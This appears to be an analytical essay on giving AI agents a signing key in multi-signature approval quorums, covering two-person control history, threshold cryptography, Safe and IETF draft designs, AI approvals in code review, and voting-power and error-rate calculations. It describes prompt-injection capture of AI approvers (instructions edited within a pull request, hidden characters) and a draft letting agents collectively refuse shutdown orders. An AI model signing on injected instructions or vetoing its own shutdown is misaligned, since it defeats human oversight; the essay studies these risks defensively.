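# Should an AI agent hold a key in a human-majority authorisation quorum?

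## What is an authorisation quorum, and what would an AI's seat in it be?

An authorisation quorum is a rule that an action goes ahead only when a set number of named key holders approve it. Organisations use them for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as opening a vault, moving a large sum of money or working on a nuclear weapon. The key holders have mostly been people. Software agents that run on large language models can now propose and sign transactions too, so an organisation can choose to give one of the keys to an AI.

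A charity, for example, might keep its money in a digital account with three keys, held by the finance director, the head of operations and an AI agent. Any two keys can release a payment. When the charity owes a contractor $600,000, the agent reads the invoice, drafts the payment and signs it. The finance director opens the request, sees nothing wrong and adds the second signature, which releases the money.

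The agent in this story is the initiator, the person or agent that proposes the action. The rule is a k-of-n threshold, where n is the number of key holders and k is the number of approvals needed, here 2-of-3. A seat is a place whose approval counts towards the threshold. Humans hold two of the three seats, so the charity has a human majority of seats, but only one human signed. The human minimum is the smallest number of human approvals with which an action can pass, and for this charity it is one. If the invoice turns out to be a forgery, the quorum has made a false approval by passing something it should have refused. If the two directors had turned down a genuine invoice, that would have been a false refusal.

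Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from a maker of multi-key accounts, describes this same arrangement of one agent, two humans and a threshold of two. The quorum is small for so large a payment. Security Alliance's *Secure Multisig Best Practices* recommends at least three signers for any such account, and seven or more once it holds over $1 million. But the small version is easier to reason about and already has most of the difficulties.

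### What a signature proves

A private key is a long secret number. Software combines it with a message, here the payment order, to compute a signature. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that something with access to the private key signed the order, and that nobody has changed the order since, even by a dollar.

The check does not show who or what used the key. One participant in *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on a forum for blockchain researchers, observes that a private key authenticates a black box, and that we need only assume the box can keep a secret.

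### From two locks to two keys

The practice of dividing control is much older than digital signatures. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories, traces it to the protection of money. In 1855 a British railway company carried £12,000 of gold from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks, and arranged the keys so that nobody on the train could open the safes. The arrangement failed because a thief with helpers inside the company got wax impressions of both keys, one of which was in an unlocked cupboard.

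In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe-deposit companies never to keep a key to a box after renting it out, and to open and close the vault with two people present. The committee was mainly concerned about liability, because a company that could not open a box alone was in a better position when a customer claimed a loss. By 1914 an Illinois company had told a court that its boxes opened only with two keys or combinations, the customer's and its own.

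The earliest military document that Pedersen found dates from June 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons. In an attachment, Jerome Wiesner, chair of the president's science advisory committee, listed the purposes of the locks, starting with protection against "an individual psychotic". The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (1993) states that its Two-Person Concept is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. A launch from the silos takes two keys, and President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that they are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

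This two-person rule is a form of separation of duties, the wider principle of dividing a task so that no single person controls all of it. (Banks use "segregation of duties" to mean two-person control itself, according to Pedersen, while in computer security the term means splitting a task among roles that one user may not hold at the same time.) Applied to a quorum, the principle suggests that the initiator should not also count as an approver. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a proposed protocol that is still a work in progress, requires the approvers to be different humans and excludes the initiator. The charity's agent fails both requirements because it is not human and it signed a payment it had proposed.

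Two-person control gives little protection when the key holders collude or when someone coerces all of them at once. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004 seized relatives of two officials who had vault keys, and stole £26.5 million.

R. Needham pointed out in 1973 that the two-key idea was relevant to computers, according to a passage on the "separation of privilege" that Shostack + Friends Blog (2005) reprints. The passage adds that one can make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for the two keys. The idea of a program holding a key is therefore not new, but no program at the time could read an invoice and decide whether to approve it.

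### From two keys to k of n

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gave the threshold a practical mathematical form. Ordinary locks quickly become impractical as the group grows. A cabinet that any six of eleven scientists can open, but no five can, needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir hides the secret in a curve instead. For a 2-of-3 rule the curve is a straight line. Say the secret is 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a slope at random, perhaps 3, which gives the line q(x) = 7 + 3x, and hands the three holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off its height at zero, which is 7. A holder alone has one point, and through one point run lines to every possible height at zero, so a single share gives nothing away. For a threshold of k the curve is a polynomial of degree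 k − 1, because k points fix such a curve and k − 1 points do not. (Real schemes do the sums modulo a prime number, which makes the "gives nothing away" exact.)

Under the 2-of-3 rule, if the group loses one share and an opponent sees one of the remaining two, the group can still recover the secret but the opponent cannot.

Shamir gives an example close to the charity's, in which a company requires three executives to sign every cheque, so a dishonest one needs at least two accomplices. He also shows that seats can be unequal. The president could hold three shares, a vice-president two and an ordinary executive one. Some current account software gives signers explicit weights. viem's *Weighted Owners* describes accounts that authorise a transaction when the signers' combined weight reaches the threshold, so an AI's seat could weigh less than a human's.

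### Counting signatures

There are two main ways to enforce a threshold on payments. In a multisig, each holder signs the same order with a separate key, and the account's software counts the valid signatures. In threshold signing, one key exists only as shares, and enough holders together compute a single signature without assembling the key. Shamir's cheque machine, by contrast, assembled a temporary copy of the key. Wikipedia's article *Threshold cryptosystem* treats separate signatures as the trivial way to get the effect of a joint signature.

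For the charity, the practical difference is mostly in record-keeping. A multisig shows which keys were used to sign, but a joint signature usually looks the same whoever took part. If the charity wants to know later whether the AI was one of the two signers, it has to keep a separate record.

In both cases the system counts approvals without access to the reasons for them. The checks in Schrock's draft are about as thorough as such checks get. The signatures must be valid and refer to the exact action, the approvers must be on the list, no two of them may share a key, there must be enough of them, and the times stated on their approvals must fall within a set window, by default 15 minutes. These checks don't show whether the contractor did the work. Schrock acknowledges that the signatures do not prove that the signers understood the action or approved it voluntarily, and that a key rebuilt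 from shares proves only that someone combined enough shares.

The Air Force's rule also covers who may serve on a two-person team. Each member must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and two people who both have only interim certification may not form a team. Account software could similarly restrict which keys may count together, but it cannot test whether a signer would notice a mistake.

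### Five roles for an AI

There are at least five things an AI could do with the charity's payment, and only some of them involve a key.

| Role | What the AI does | Effect on the 2-of-3 count |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Drafts the payment and puts it before the key holders | None |
| Adviser | Reads the invoice and reports what it found | None; the directors may ignore the report |
| Signer | Approves the payment with its own key | Supplies one of the two approvals |
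| Veto holder | Blocks the payment or lets it continue | Its consent adds nothing; its refusal stops the payment |
| Executor | Submits the payment once the approvals are in | None |

Proposing, confirming and executing a transaction are separate acts, even when one piece of software performs several of them. In Ledger's *Multi Signature Flow*, a guide for programmers, one owner proposes a transaction, a second confirms it, and the transaction executes once the threshold is met.

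Bucci and Lu's main distinction in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, is between advising and executing. A system that advises influences a decision but exercises no authority, while one that executes acts as a delegate, within limits granted by somebody with the right to act. They also insist that being able to do something is different from having the authority to do it, so an agent's skill at reading invoices does not by itself entitle it to approve them.

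Signing falls between advice and execution. The agent's signature moves no money on its own, but it replaced the approval that the finance director would otherwise have needed from her colleague. Advice, however persuasive, cannot formally replace a human approval. An AI with a veto can wrongly block a payment, but it cannot supply an approval that a bad payment lacks. An AI that executes payments can delay them or fail to send them, but the account will reject any order that the signers did not sign. The dispute is therefore about the AI signer, because its approval counts.

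An AI with a seat in the quorum may help choose the other members as well as approve payments. In Safe's accounts, the owners who approve payments also confirm changes to the list of owners and to the threshold. Safe's help page warns that such a change may need confirmation from several owners.

### What it means for an AI to hold a key

A human key holder typically keeps the key on a device and presses a button to use it. A language model takes in text and produces text, and a program around the model turns some of that output into actions, which can include signing. The key is stored where that program can reach it. Prediction Market Agent Tooling's *Deploy your Prediction Market Agent with Safe* tells the user to put the owner's private key in an environment variable, a setting that the agent's program reads. The account handles this key like any other. Privy, which supplies wallet software,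 lets customers form a quorum from human users, keys used by servers, or both.

There are sturdier places for the key than a settings file, and the blockchain forum discussion goes through several. The owner can run the agent and its key inside sealed hardware, from which an intruder on the server should be unable to extract anything, provided the hardware itself holds up. Or the owner can divide the key among several machines that each run a copy of the agent and sign jointly when the copies agree. A cloud provider's key service is simpler: it signs when the agent asks and never shows the agent the key. (Security Alliance's rule that all signers must use hardware wallets, small devices that normally wait for a person to confirm, is hard to square with a signer that has no hands.)

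These measures protect the key from theft, but they do much less to protect the judgement that decides when to use it. An agent whose key is perfectly secret will still sign a bad payment if the text it reads leads it to. Anyone who writes the agent's standing instructions, supplies the documents it reads, alters the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or runs the computer that hosts it may therefore be able to influence the signature. Human signers can be deceived too, but their colleagues don't normally control the system that makes their decisions. If the head of operations administers the machine that hosts the charity's agent, she may in effect hold two of the three keys, enough to pay anyone she likes.

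Some participants in the forum discussion would drop the secret key and have the account accept a proof that a particular model produced the order. The charity would then know which model had approved the payment, but not whether the approval was a good one.

### The two questions

The first question is whether such a seat is safe. Does replacing a human's approval with an AI's make false approvals rarer or more common, and can the humans still stop what they want to stop? The answer depends a good deal on whether the signers are independent, meaning that one signer's errors don't make another's more likely.

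The second question is whether an AI should be refused the seat because it lacks objectivity, which here means judging a request on its merits, without a stake in the outcome or a systematic leaning. The mechanism doesn't require objective signers. Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and a finance director who wants her own project finished on time is not objective about the contractor's invoice. An AI's leanings may still be less tolerable than hers. An objective AI also wouldn't necessarily be safe, since it could judge a forged invoice on its apparent merits and sign for it.

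## Who gives an AI a key today, who refuses, and for what reasons?

Some systems already count an AI's signature towards a threshold, and some proposed protocols forbid it. Safe counts the signature and Schrock does not, but they agree that an agent should never be able to act alone. They disagree about whether an agent's approval can replace a human's.

### The agent signs its own proposal

In Safe's version of the charity's arrangement, the agent signs a short code that software computes from the payment's contents. It then sends the payment and the signature to a service that lists the payment for the human owners, one of whom can complete it.

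Safe gives security as the reason for involving a human. Someone who talks the agent into a malicious payment still can't get the money, because a person has to sign too. But collecting the approvals can take minutes or hours. Safe also advises having more owners than the threshold requires, so the account still works if somebody loses a key.

The guide offers 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 as alternatives to 2-of-3. With one agent among the owners, 2-of-3 requires at least one human approval, 3-of-5 requires two and 5-of-7 requires four. All three meet Safe's stated condition of at least one human approval.

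An agent that has just drafted a payment is very unlikely to refuse to sign it, so its signature adds no check on the payments it proposes. Under a 2-of-3 rule, either of the charity's directors can in effect approve those payments alone. The agent's key would provide a stronger check if a director proposed the payment and the agent had to decide whether to sign.

### The AI as a check on the human

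In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants the AI to do that kind of checking. He is writing about one person's computer and wallet rather than a company account. Under his 2-of-2 rule, risky actions would need approval from both the human and a language model.

His reason is that people and models make different mistakes. People are absent-minded, fall for tricks and don't regularly study records of past scams. Models also make mistakes and fall for tricks, including attacks optimised against them. If most of the scams that fool the human don't fool the model, and vice versa, then requiring both to approve should stop far more scams than relying on either alone.

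Buterin calls this a hope, and his evidence is anecdotal. When he told his own agent to send an email that was a scam, the model refused once and another time warned him to reconsider. But he also reports that a small model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when the actual distance is 2,768 km.

He would let the agent spend up to $100 a day without asking, which he considers reasonable for someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses. He would also limit the number of these payments and the data attached to them, because a hijacked agent could leak personal information through a public blockchain. The human holds only one of the two seats, which is not a majority, but can still overrule the model with much more friction or after a delay.

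*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also makes the AI's signature compulsory for some payments, but it doesn't always require the human's. The paper proposes a standard for transactions in which agents handle a user's money. The standard includes an underwriter, which prices the risk of a job and compensates the user if the job fails in a way its policy covers.

In their running example, a man called Andy tells his AI assistant to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. A service provider's agent will do the exchange for $2, the underwriter charges $0.20 for cover, and the provider puts up $1 as collateral. Before the $10 leaves Andy's account the assistant must approve, and so must either Andy or the underwriter. (If Andy had made the request himself, his approval or the underwriter's would be enough.)

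The assistant and the underwriter can release the money without Andy's signature on the release, although he has to sign for the premium beforehand. The underwriter is a plausible substitute for him, presumably because it pays when it is wrong. If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, they can't release the money this way, and the job ends unless Andy signs a statement that he accepts the whole risk.

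### Designs that count only humans

The clearest refusals are in Internet-Drafts, such as Schrock's EP-QUORUM, now in version 04. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts are individual proposals and have no standing as IETF standards. The IETF tells readers to cite a draft only as "work in progress", and each draft lapses after six months unless somebody renews it.

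EP-QUORUM excludes the initiator and checks signatures, keys, numbers and times. It also has rules on roles and order. Schrock's example policy requires a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general to approve in that order. Each person can approve only in a stated role, so a genuine signature from the wrong officer fails. When a policy sets an order, as this one does, the approvals must follow it and have increasing times.

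No person may fill two places, and the initiator may not fill any. No key may appear twice, in case somebody has enrolled one device under two names. The software then counts the approvals, compares their order with the list, and checks that their stated times increase and fall within the window. A single bad signature makes the whole quorum fail, and the software treats anything it does not recognise as a failure.

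An organisation can also require each approval to contain a digest of the completed approval before it, which proves that the inspector general signed after the other two. Earlier versions of the draft used a weaker link that did not prove this, because the signers could prepare it in advance and then sign in reverse order.

These checks can confirm that the keys and names are different, but not that each signer is a person rather than a program. The signer's device must report that it verified its user, typically with a fingerprint or a PIN. Beyond that, the system relies on the directory of approvers. Schrock concedes that the quorum does not stop one person who controls several enrolled identities. An AI agent enrolled under an employee's name would presumably pose a similar problem.

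Schrock argues that the rule lets an organisation give an agent real authority, because neither a hijacked agent nor a single compromised approver can act alone. Safe's 2-of-3 account stops a hijacked agent from acting alone, but once that agent has signed, one deceived director is enough to complete the payment.

*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), another individual draft, reaches a similar result with two kinds of document. The agent signs an Intent, which describes the action and states who may approve it, how many approvals it needs, the time limit and what happens if nobody answers. The approvers then sign Countersignatures. In one example, an agent asks to publish a post on a company's page, and both the marketing chief and the brand lead have to countersign within 15 minutes. In another, an agent asks to release a payment to a supplier, and the request is denied because the controller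 doesn't respond within ten minutes.

The agent signs its proposal in much the same way cryptographically in Safe's design and in Kumaresan's, but only Safe's account counts that signature toward the quorum. If the charity adopted counter-sign with a quorum of two, its agent could still read the invoice, draft the $600,000 payment and sign the request, but both directors would have to approve it.

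Kumaresan's main worry is the service that requests and collects approvals, because in many current systems it can also fabricate them. Each approver therefore signs with a key that the service does not hold.

### A draft with AI votes and human votes

Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, sorts agents into five tiers by risk. The draft, another individual proposal, expired on 30 July 2026. Its top tier covers weaponised systems and export-controlled general AI. These agents must run on machines with no network connection, under the control of several parties, and with a human in the loop for approvals. They must also report to a supervising authority in real time and may not operate offline. Aylward lists these requirements in a table with a few words per tier and calls the table illustrative.

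The draft is more specific about updates to an agent's own software. A council of five AI systems, called Wardens, examines each proposed update. If at least three Wardens rate it low-risk, the authority approves it without human involvement. If any Warden rates it high-risk, or if they disagree, the update goes to a human board, where, for example, three of five members must sign. These rules conflict when three Wardens rate an update low-risk and two rate it high-risk. The cautious reading is that the humans then decide. Aylward includes the Wardens partly to stop an attacker from overwhelming human reviewers with requests and slipping a malicious change through.

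Agents in the top two tiers also vote on orders from the authority. If more than 75% of them reject a validly signed command as anomalous, such as an order to shut down a hospital, they ignore it, restrict their own activity and alert the human board. Aylward intends this as a defence against a hacked authority. But it also gives the agents a collective veto over their own shutdown, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's principle that critical decisions remain with humans.

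### Code review, where AI approvals already count

Many software teams use an authorisation quorum every day. A programmer submits a proposed change to the shared code, called a pull request, and a rule can block the change until a set number of colleagues approve it. Code review is an imperfect guide to payments because a team can usually undo a bad code change, but companies have tried AI approvals in code review and published figures.

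GitHub, a large host of shared code, recently began letting administrators count an approval from its AI assistant, Copilot, towards the number a change requires. According to an earlier version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, Copilot always left a comment, which did not count. GitHub announced the new option in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, dated 1 September 2026. The feature is a public preview and is off by default. When it is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule just as a teammate's would, according to GitHub. In a project that requires only one approval, Copilot's can be enough. Administrators can restrict the feature to certain files, and any new edit after Copilot has approved cancels the approval, as it would a human's.

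GitHub is stricter with people who assign work to Copilot. If someone asks Copilot to write a change, their own approval of it doesn't count, and somebody else has to approve it. In effect, GitHub treats the person who made the request as the initiator.

Some companies had already built their own AI approval systems. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a system that approves changes a model labels low risk. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a group of AI reviewers that each examine one aspect of a change. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes an agent at Ona that approves changes meeting six criteria, such as touching no login code and no databases. Customer.io's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* and Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck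 now* describe similar systems, and Rewind credits Intercom as one of its influences.

| Company | What the AI approves without a human reviewer | Reported effect on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 58% of changes in its largest repository | Average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 |
| Intercom | Over 19% of changes | In a pilot, approval was 6 to 16 times faster at the 75th percentile |
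| Ona (Stark) | Changes that meet the six criteria | Median time to first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes |
| Customer.io | Changes below a complexity limit | Median approval took 33 minutes, against 3.5 hours before |

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, some of which sell AI tools to programmers. The speed gains are large enough that they are probably real, even though Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. The evidence on safety is weaker.

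Vercel has the best evidence. Its engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without human review and did not have to undo any of them, which puts the true rate of reverts below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Of 513 low-risk changes that humans did review, the engineers undid two, or 0.39%. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but it does not seem to have assigned changes to the two groups at random. The 513 reviewed changes are 43% of the total, which is also the share of low-risk changes that Vercel says people reviewed voluntarily. Engineers may well have asked for review when they were less sure of a change, which would have made the reviewed group riskier to begin with.

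Intercom reports that its engineers undid 0.53% of back-end changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by humans. These figures compare who wrote the changes, not who approved them, and the AI may have had easier jobs. Such figures also count only the mistakes somebody noticed, so they would miss a deliberately hidden flaw. And unlike Intercom's engineers, the charity can't undo its mistake if it pays a forger.

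### The case for the seat

Speed and cost are the simplest reasons for giving an AI a seat. Vercel pays about $0.054 per assessment, or $51 a week for the whole repository, which is less than any human reviewer would cost.

Another reason is that the human approvals may have added little protection. Before Vercel changed its review process, it found that people approved over half of changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Intercom argues that reviewers who receive more AI-written code than they can read start to approve it without looking. It also notes that humans had approved every product change that caused its past outages.

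If AI takes the easy cases, people should have more attention for the hard ones, and Vercel's results partly support this. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to about five, and comments about security in reviews of high-risk changes rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But people rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often as before (11.9%, down from 12.4%). Schrock, who also worries about tired approvers, proposes instead reserving the quorum for rare actions with serious consequences, which the charity could do fairly easily but a team that merges 400 changes a week can't.

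Two cases at these firms also give some support to Buterin's claim that humans and models fail differently. Intercom's system flagged a one-line wording change that looked harmless, but the new text contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. At Vercel, the model labelled a change to the site's redirects as high-risk, a human reviewer approved it anyway, and it caused an incident. Both are single cases that the companies chose to report.

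In the Vercel case, the AI's warning would have prevented the incident only if the AI's consent had been compulsory, as it is in Buterin's 2-of-2. Under the charity's 2-of-3 rule, two directors can ignore the agent's refusal, and the agent's approval can replace the more sceptical director's. The different failure modes of humans and AIs are therefore a good reason to require approval from both, but a much weaker reason to let one replace the other.

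A quorum of humans gives little protection against collusion, and Schrock forbids implementers to claim otherwise. Requiring an AI's signature might help, because the conspirators would also have to corrupt the agent. But this argument also fails under a 2-of-3 rule, where the directors can pay a fake contractor without the agent. It holds only if the AI must sign, like the assistant in the rule that Hua and colleagues propose, and if neither director controls it.

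### The case against the seat

The most obvious objection to the charity's agent is self-approval, since it signs a payment it drafted. Something close to this happens at Intercom, where in four weeks an AI model wrote 497 changes that the company's AI approval system reviewed, approved and shipped without a human. The writer and the reviewer are separate programs with separate instructions, but Intercom's account does not show how different their mistakes are.

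Ona's arrangement mostly avoids self-approval. Stark says a human typically writes the change, the AI approves it and a human merges it. Self-approval is therefore a reason not to count an agent's signature on its own draft, but it doesn't rule out a seat for an agent that signs only what other people propose.

The accountability objection is harder to answer. Kumaresan wants a chain of signatures that leads from every action to a named human. Schrock accepts that determined people can defeat a quorum, but values having their names on record, which should deter some of them. An AI's signature can identify a model and a key, but there is no person behind the signature who could be deterred by being named.

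The companies reply that a human remains responsible for the outcome. Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and to reverse it if something breaks. At Ona, Stark treats the human's click on the merge button as the approval that auditors can trace. This does put a name on every action. But the name can belong to the engineer who proposed the change, and then the only second opinion came from the AI. (Whether the law would accept such an approval is a separate question, as it is for AI systems on company boards.)

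The remaining objection is capture, where an outsider gains control of the signer's judgement. GitHub's documentation contains an example. When Copilot reviews a change, it reads its instructions from the proposed version of the code rather than the existing one, which GitHub says lets people test new instructions before adopting them. This also lets someone proposing a change edit Copilot's instructions as part of that change, whereas they could try to persuade a human reviewer but couldn't rewrite the reviewer's instructions.

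Vercel designed its system to limit this risk. The model can't run code or call other software, and it can return only one of two labels. The system removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, and it never automatically approves changes from authors it doesn't trust. Vercel concludes that a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved. This seems too optimistic, because the point of such an attack would be to make a dangerous change look low-risk. If the attack worked, the change would still have to pass Vercel's fixed rules, which send a change to a human when it touches 100 or more files or a protected part of the code.

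## Does a human majority of seats leave humans in control?

The charity's directors hold two of its three keys, but once the agent has signed a payment, either director can release the money even if the other has refused.

### How many humans must sign

Suppose AI agents hold *a* seats in a quorum and an action needs *k* approvals. The agents can supply at most *a* approvals, so humans must supply at least *k* − *a*. This human minimum is zero once the number of agents reaches *k*. If a charity had three human key holders and two agents, and any two approvals released a payment, humans would hold most of the seats but the agents could empty the account without them.

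Humans can act without the AI agents only if the number of human seats, n − a, is at least the threshold k. If agents hold three of seven seats and the threshold is five, the four humans can't pay a bill on their own.

One might also want humans to supply most of the signatures on every approval. If all *a* agents sign an approval that has only the minimum *k* signatures, humans supply the other *k* − *a*, which is a majority only if *k* > 2*a*.

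When humans hold a majority of seats and the threshold is a bare majority, the agents can't approve anything alone, and the humans can approve anything they all agree on. But the agents may need to persuade only one person, as they would if they held four of nine seats and the threshold were five.

The table applies these formulas to the three arrangements that Safe recommends, each with a single agent:

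| Rule | Human minimum | Can humans act without the AI? | Human signatures if the AI signs | Human refusals needed to stop a payment the AI has signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | Yes, if both sign | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | Yes, if any three of four sign | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | Yes, if any five of six sign | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 |

The charity has the weakest of these and no spare human key. If the head of operations loses her key, every payment needs the agent's signature. The two larger quorums can each lose one human key before this happens.

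These figures assume one agent. If the charity added a second agent and left the threshold at two, the human minimum would fall to zero. The charity would have to raise the threshold by one for each agent it added to keep the minimum the same.

Software can enforce the count reliably. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test with three key holders and 1,000 approval events in each of seven scenarios. Events passed when the number of valid signatures reached the threshold, k, and failed otherwise, and the software caught an attempt to count one key twice. According to the paper, an attacker has to compromise at least k different key holders, but a forger can deceive a key holder into signing without obtaining her key.

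A cap on the AI's share of the votes has much the same weakness as a human majority of seats, because many of the humans may not vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes such a cap for DAOs, online organisations that typically let holders of a digital token vote on shared funds, and notes that no DAO enforces one. It cites average participation of 6.3%. If agents held 10% of the voting power and always voted, while humans turned out at that rate, the agents would cast nearly two thirds of the votes. An agent that answers at any hour has a similar advantage in a quorum, since a payment can go through as soon as k approvals arrive.

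### Voting power

Another way to measure control is by how often one member's vote would change the result. Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, but most people know it as the Banzhaf index, after John Banzhaf, who reinvented it in 1965. It is the probability that a member's vote is decisive if every other member votes yes or no on the toss of a coin (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*).

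In the charity's quorum, the agent's vote is decisive when the directors disagree, which happens in two of the four possible combinations of their votes. The agent's voting power is therefore 1/2, and so is each director's. In any plain k-of-n rule the seats are interchangeable, so an AI's seat has the same voting power as a human's.

In a k-of-n quorum, a member is decisive when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members approve. The probability of this is C(n − 1, k − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose those k − 1 members. That gives 3/8 for 3-of-5 and 15/64, or about 23%, for 5-of-7. The normalised index divides each member's power by the total, so it is 1/5 and 1/7 in these quorums. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the normalised index to compare different rules. With three members, for example, each has an index of 1/3 under both majority rule and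 unanimity, but the chance of being decisive is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity.

For a quorum, it helps to split this power in two, as the sociologist James Coleman did in 1971. In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) define his power to prevent action as the probability that a member is decisive, given that the action passed. His power to initiate action is the same probability given that the action failed, regardless of who drafted the payment. Under the charity's rule, the agent scores 1/2 on both. If all three had to sign, the agent's power to prevent would be 1 and its power to initiate 1/7, because one of the seven failing combinations lacks only the agent's approval. A compulsory seat gives the AI a lot of power to block payments and little power to get them approved, which is safer than the reverse when a payment can't be undone.

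Some account software lets an organisation give the agent's signature less weight, but that doesn't always reduce the agent's power. Suppose there are two directors, whose signatures count for two each, and the agent's counts for one. If a payment needs three, any two signers can still approve it, so the agent has as much power as before. If it needs four, both directors must sign and the agent's signature never matters. Luxembourg had the same problem in the European Economic Community's council from 1958 to 1972. It had one vote, the other members had two or four each, and a decision needed twelve, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

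The mismatch can also favour the member with the large vote. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, considers a member with 20% of the weight under a 50% threshold. As the number of small members grows, the large member's normalised Banzhaf index approaches 1. By this measure, an organisation that gave an agent a fifth of the votes and divided the rest among many staff would give the agent nearly all the power.

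The calculation also assumes that members vote independently. If the head of operations controls the agent, the two of them vote as a bloc. Her power rises from 1/2 to 1, and the finance director's falls to zero.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption that people vote at random against US and European elections and rejected it. If votes were random, the chance of casting the decisive vote would fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, but they found that it falls roughly in proportion to one over the number itself. The charity's directors presumably agree about most invoices, so the agent would be decisive much less than half the time. The index describes what the rule allows, but estimating how often the agent's signature would let a forgery through requires error rates.

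### What happens when signers make mistakes

All the error rates below are illustrative. Suppose each human wrongly approves 10% of bad requests and the signers' errors are independent. If both directors must sign, a forged invoice gets through 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.

If any two of the three can approve, the forgery gets through when both directors miss it, or when exactly one does and the agent approves. Exactly one director misses it 18% of the time (2 × 10% × 90%). The rate of false approvals is therefore:

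1% + 18% × the AI's error rate

With an AI as fallible as the humans, the quorum approves 2.8% of bad requests. With an AI that wrongly approves only 2% of bad requests, the figure is 1.36%, and with a captured AI that signs everything, it is 19%. If the AI must sign in addition to both directors, the quorum's error rate is instead the original 1% multiplied by the AI's error rate. The quorum then approves 0.1% of bad requests with an AI as fallible as a human, and 1% with a captured AI.

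The compulsory signature looks much better until one considers the genuine invoices. Suppose each signer, including an uncaptured AI, approves 95% of those.

| Who must approve | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both directors, no AI | 1% | 90.3% |
| Any two of three, AI errs like a human | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| Any two of three, AI wrongly approves 2% | 1.36% | 99.3% |
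| Any two of three, AI always signs | 19% | 99.8% |
| All three, AI errs like a human | 0.1% | 85.7% |
| All three, AI always signs | 1% | 90.3% |

About one genuine payment in seven fails when all three signatures are required, compared with fewer than one in a hundred under 2-of-3. A captured AI could also refuse every payment instead of approving every one. Under 2-of-3, both directors would then have to sign each payment, but if the AI's signature were compulsory, no payment would go through.

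Which errors matter more depends on their cost. Suppose the charity receives 1,000 requests for $600,000 each, of which ten are forged. Compared with requiring both directors, the 2-of-3 rule with an equally fallible AI lets through an extra 0.18 forgeries on average, worth $108,000, but avoids about 89 false refusals. It is therefore worthwhile only if a false refusal costs more than about $1,200 to sort out. This threshold falls to about $240 with the 2% AI and rises to about $11,500 with a captured AI. A refused contractor can usually resend the invoice with more evidence, so I expect many charities to prefer to require both directors for large payments and use the 2-of-3 rule for small ones.

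The 19% figure applies if both directors get a chance to approve. If the agent signs and only the finance director sees the request, the figure is 10%. But a forger she turns down can still try the head of operations.

### Adding an AI or replacing a human

Whether the 2% AI makes the charity safer depends on what the charity had before. If three humans shared a 2-of-3 quorum, their false approval rate was 2.8%, and replacing one of them with the AI cuts it to 1.36%. If both directors had to sign, their rate was 1%, and adding the AI without raising the threshold increases it to 1.36%. Even a perfectly accurate AI could not bring that rate below 1%, because the two directors can still approve a forgery without it.

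The gain from replacing a human also depends on how likely capture is. Suppose nobody can capture the third human, but an attacker sometimes captures the AI and makes it sign everything. The AI is then the worse choice if an attacker controls it during more than about 8% of bad requests. An agent is unlikely to be captured on 8% of ordinary days, but the rate will tend to be higher during bad requests, because the person who sends a forged invoice also has a reason to manipulate the agent.

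Adding the AI and raising the threshold by one avoids this problem. The minimum number of human signatures then equals the old threshold, so a captured AI that always signs leaves the original human quorum in place. If three humans with a 2-of-3 rule add an equally fallible AI and move to 3-of-4, false approvals fall from 2.8% to 0.37%. If the AI is captured, the rate returns to 2.8%. Good requests pass 98.6% of the time instead of 99.3%, which seems a small loss. This assumes that the humans check as carefully as before.

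When a quorum requires both signatures, as in Buterin's 2-of-2, a human and the AI with a 2% error rate together wrongly approve 0.2% of bad requests, compared with 1% for two humans. If the AI is captured, the rate rises to 10%, because only the human can still catch the forgery.

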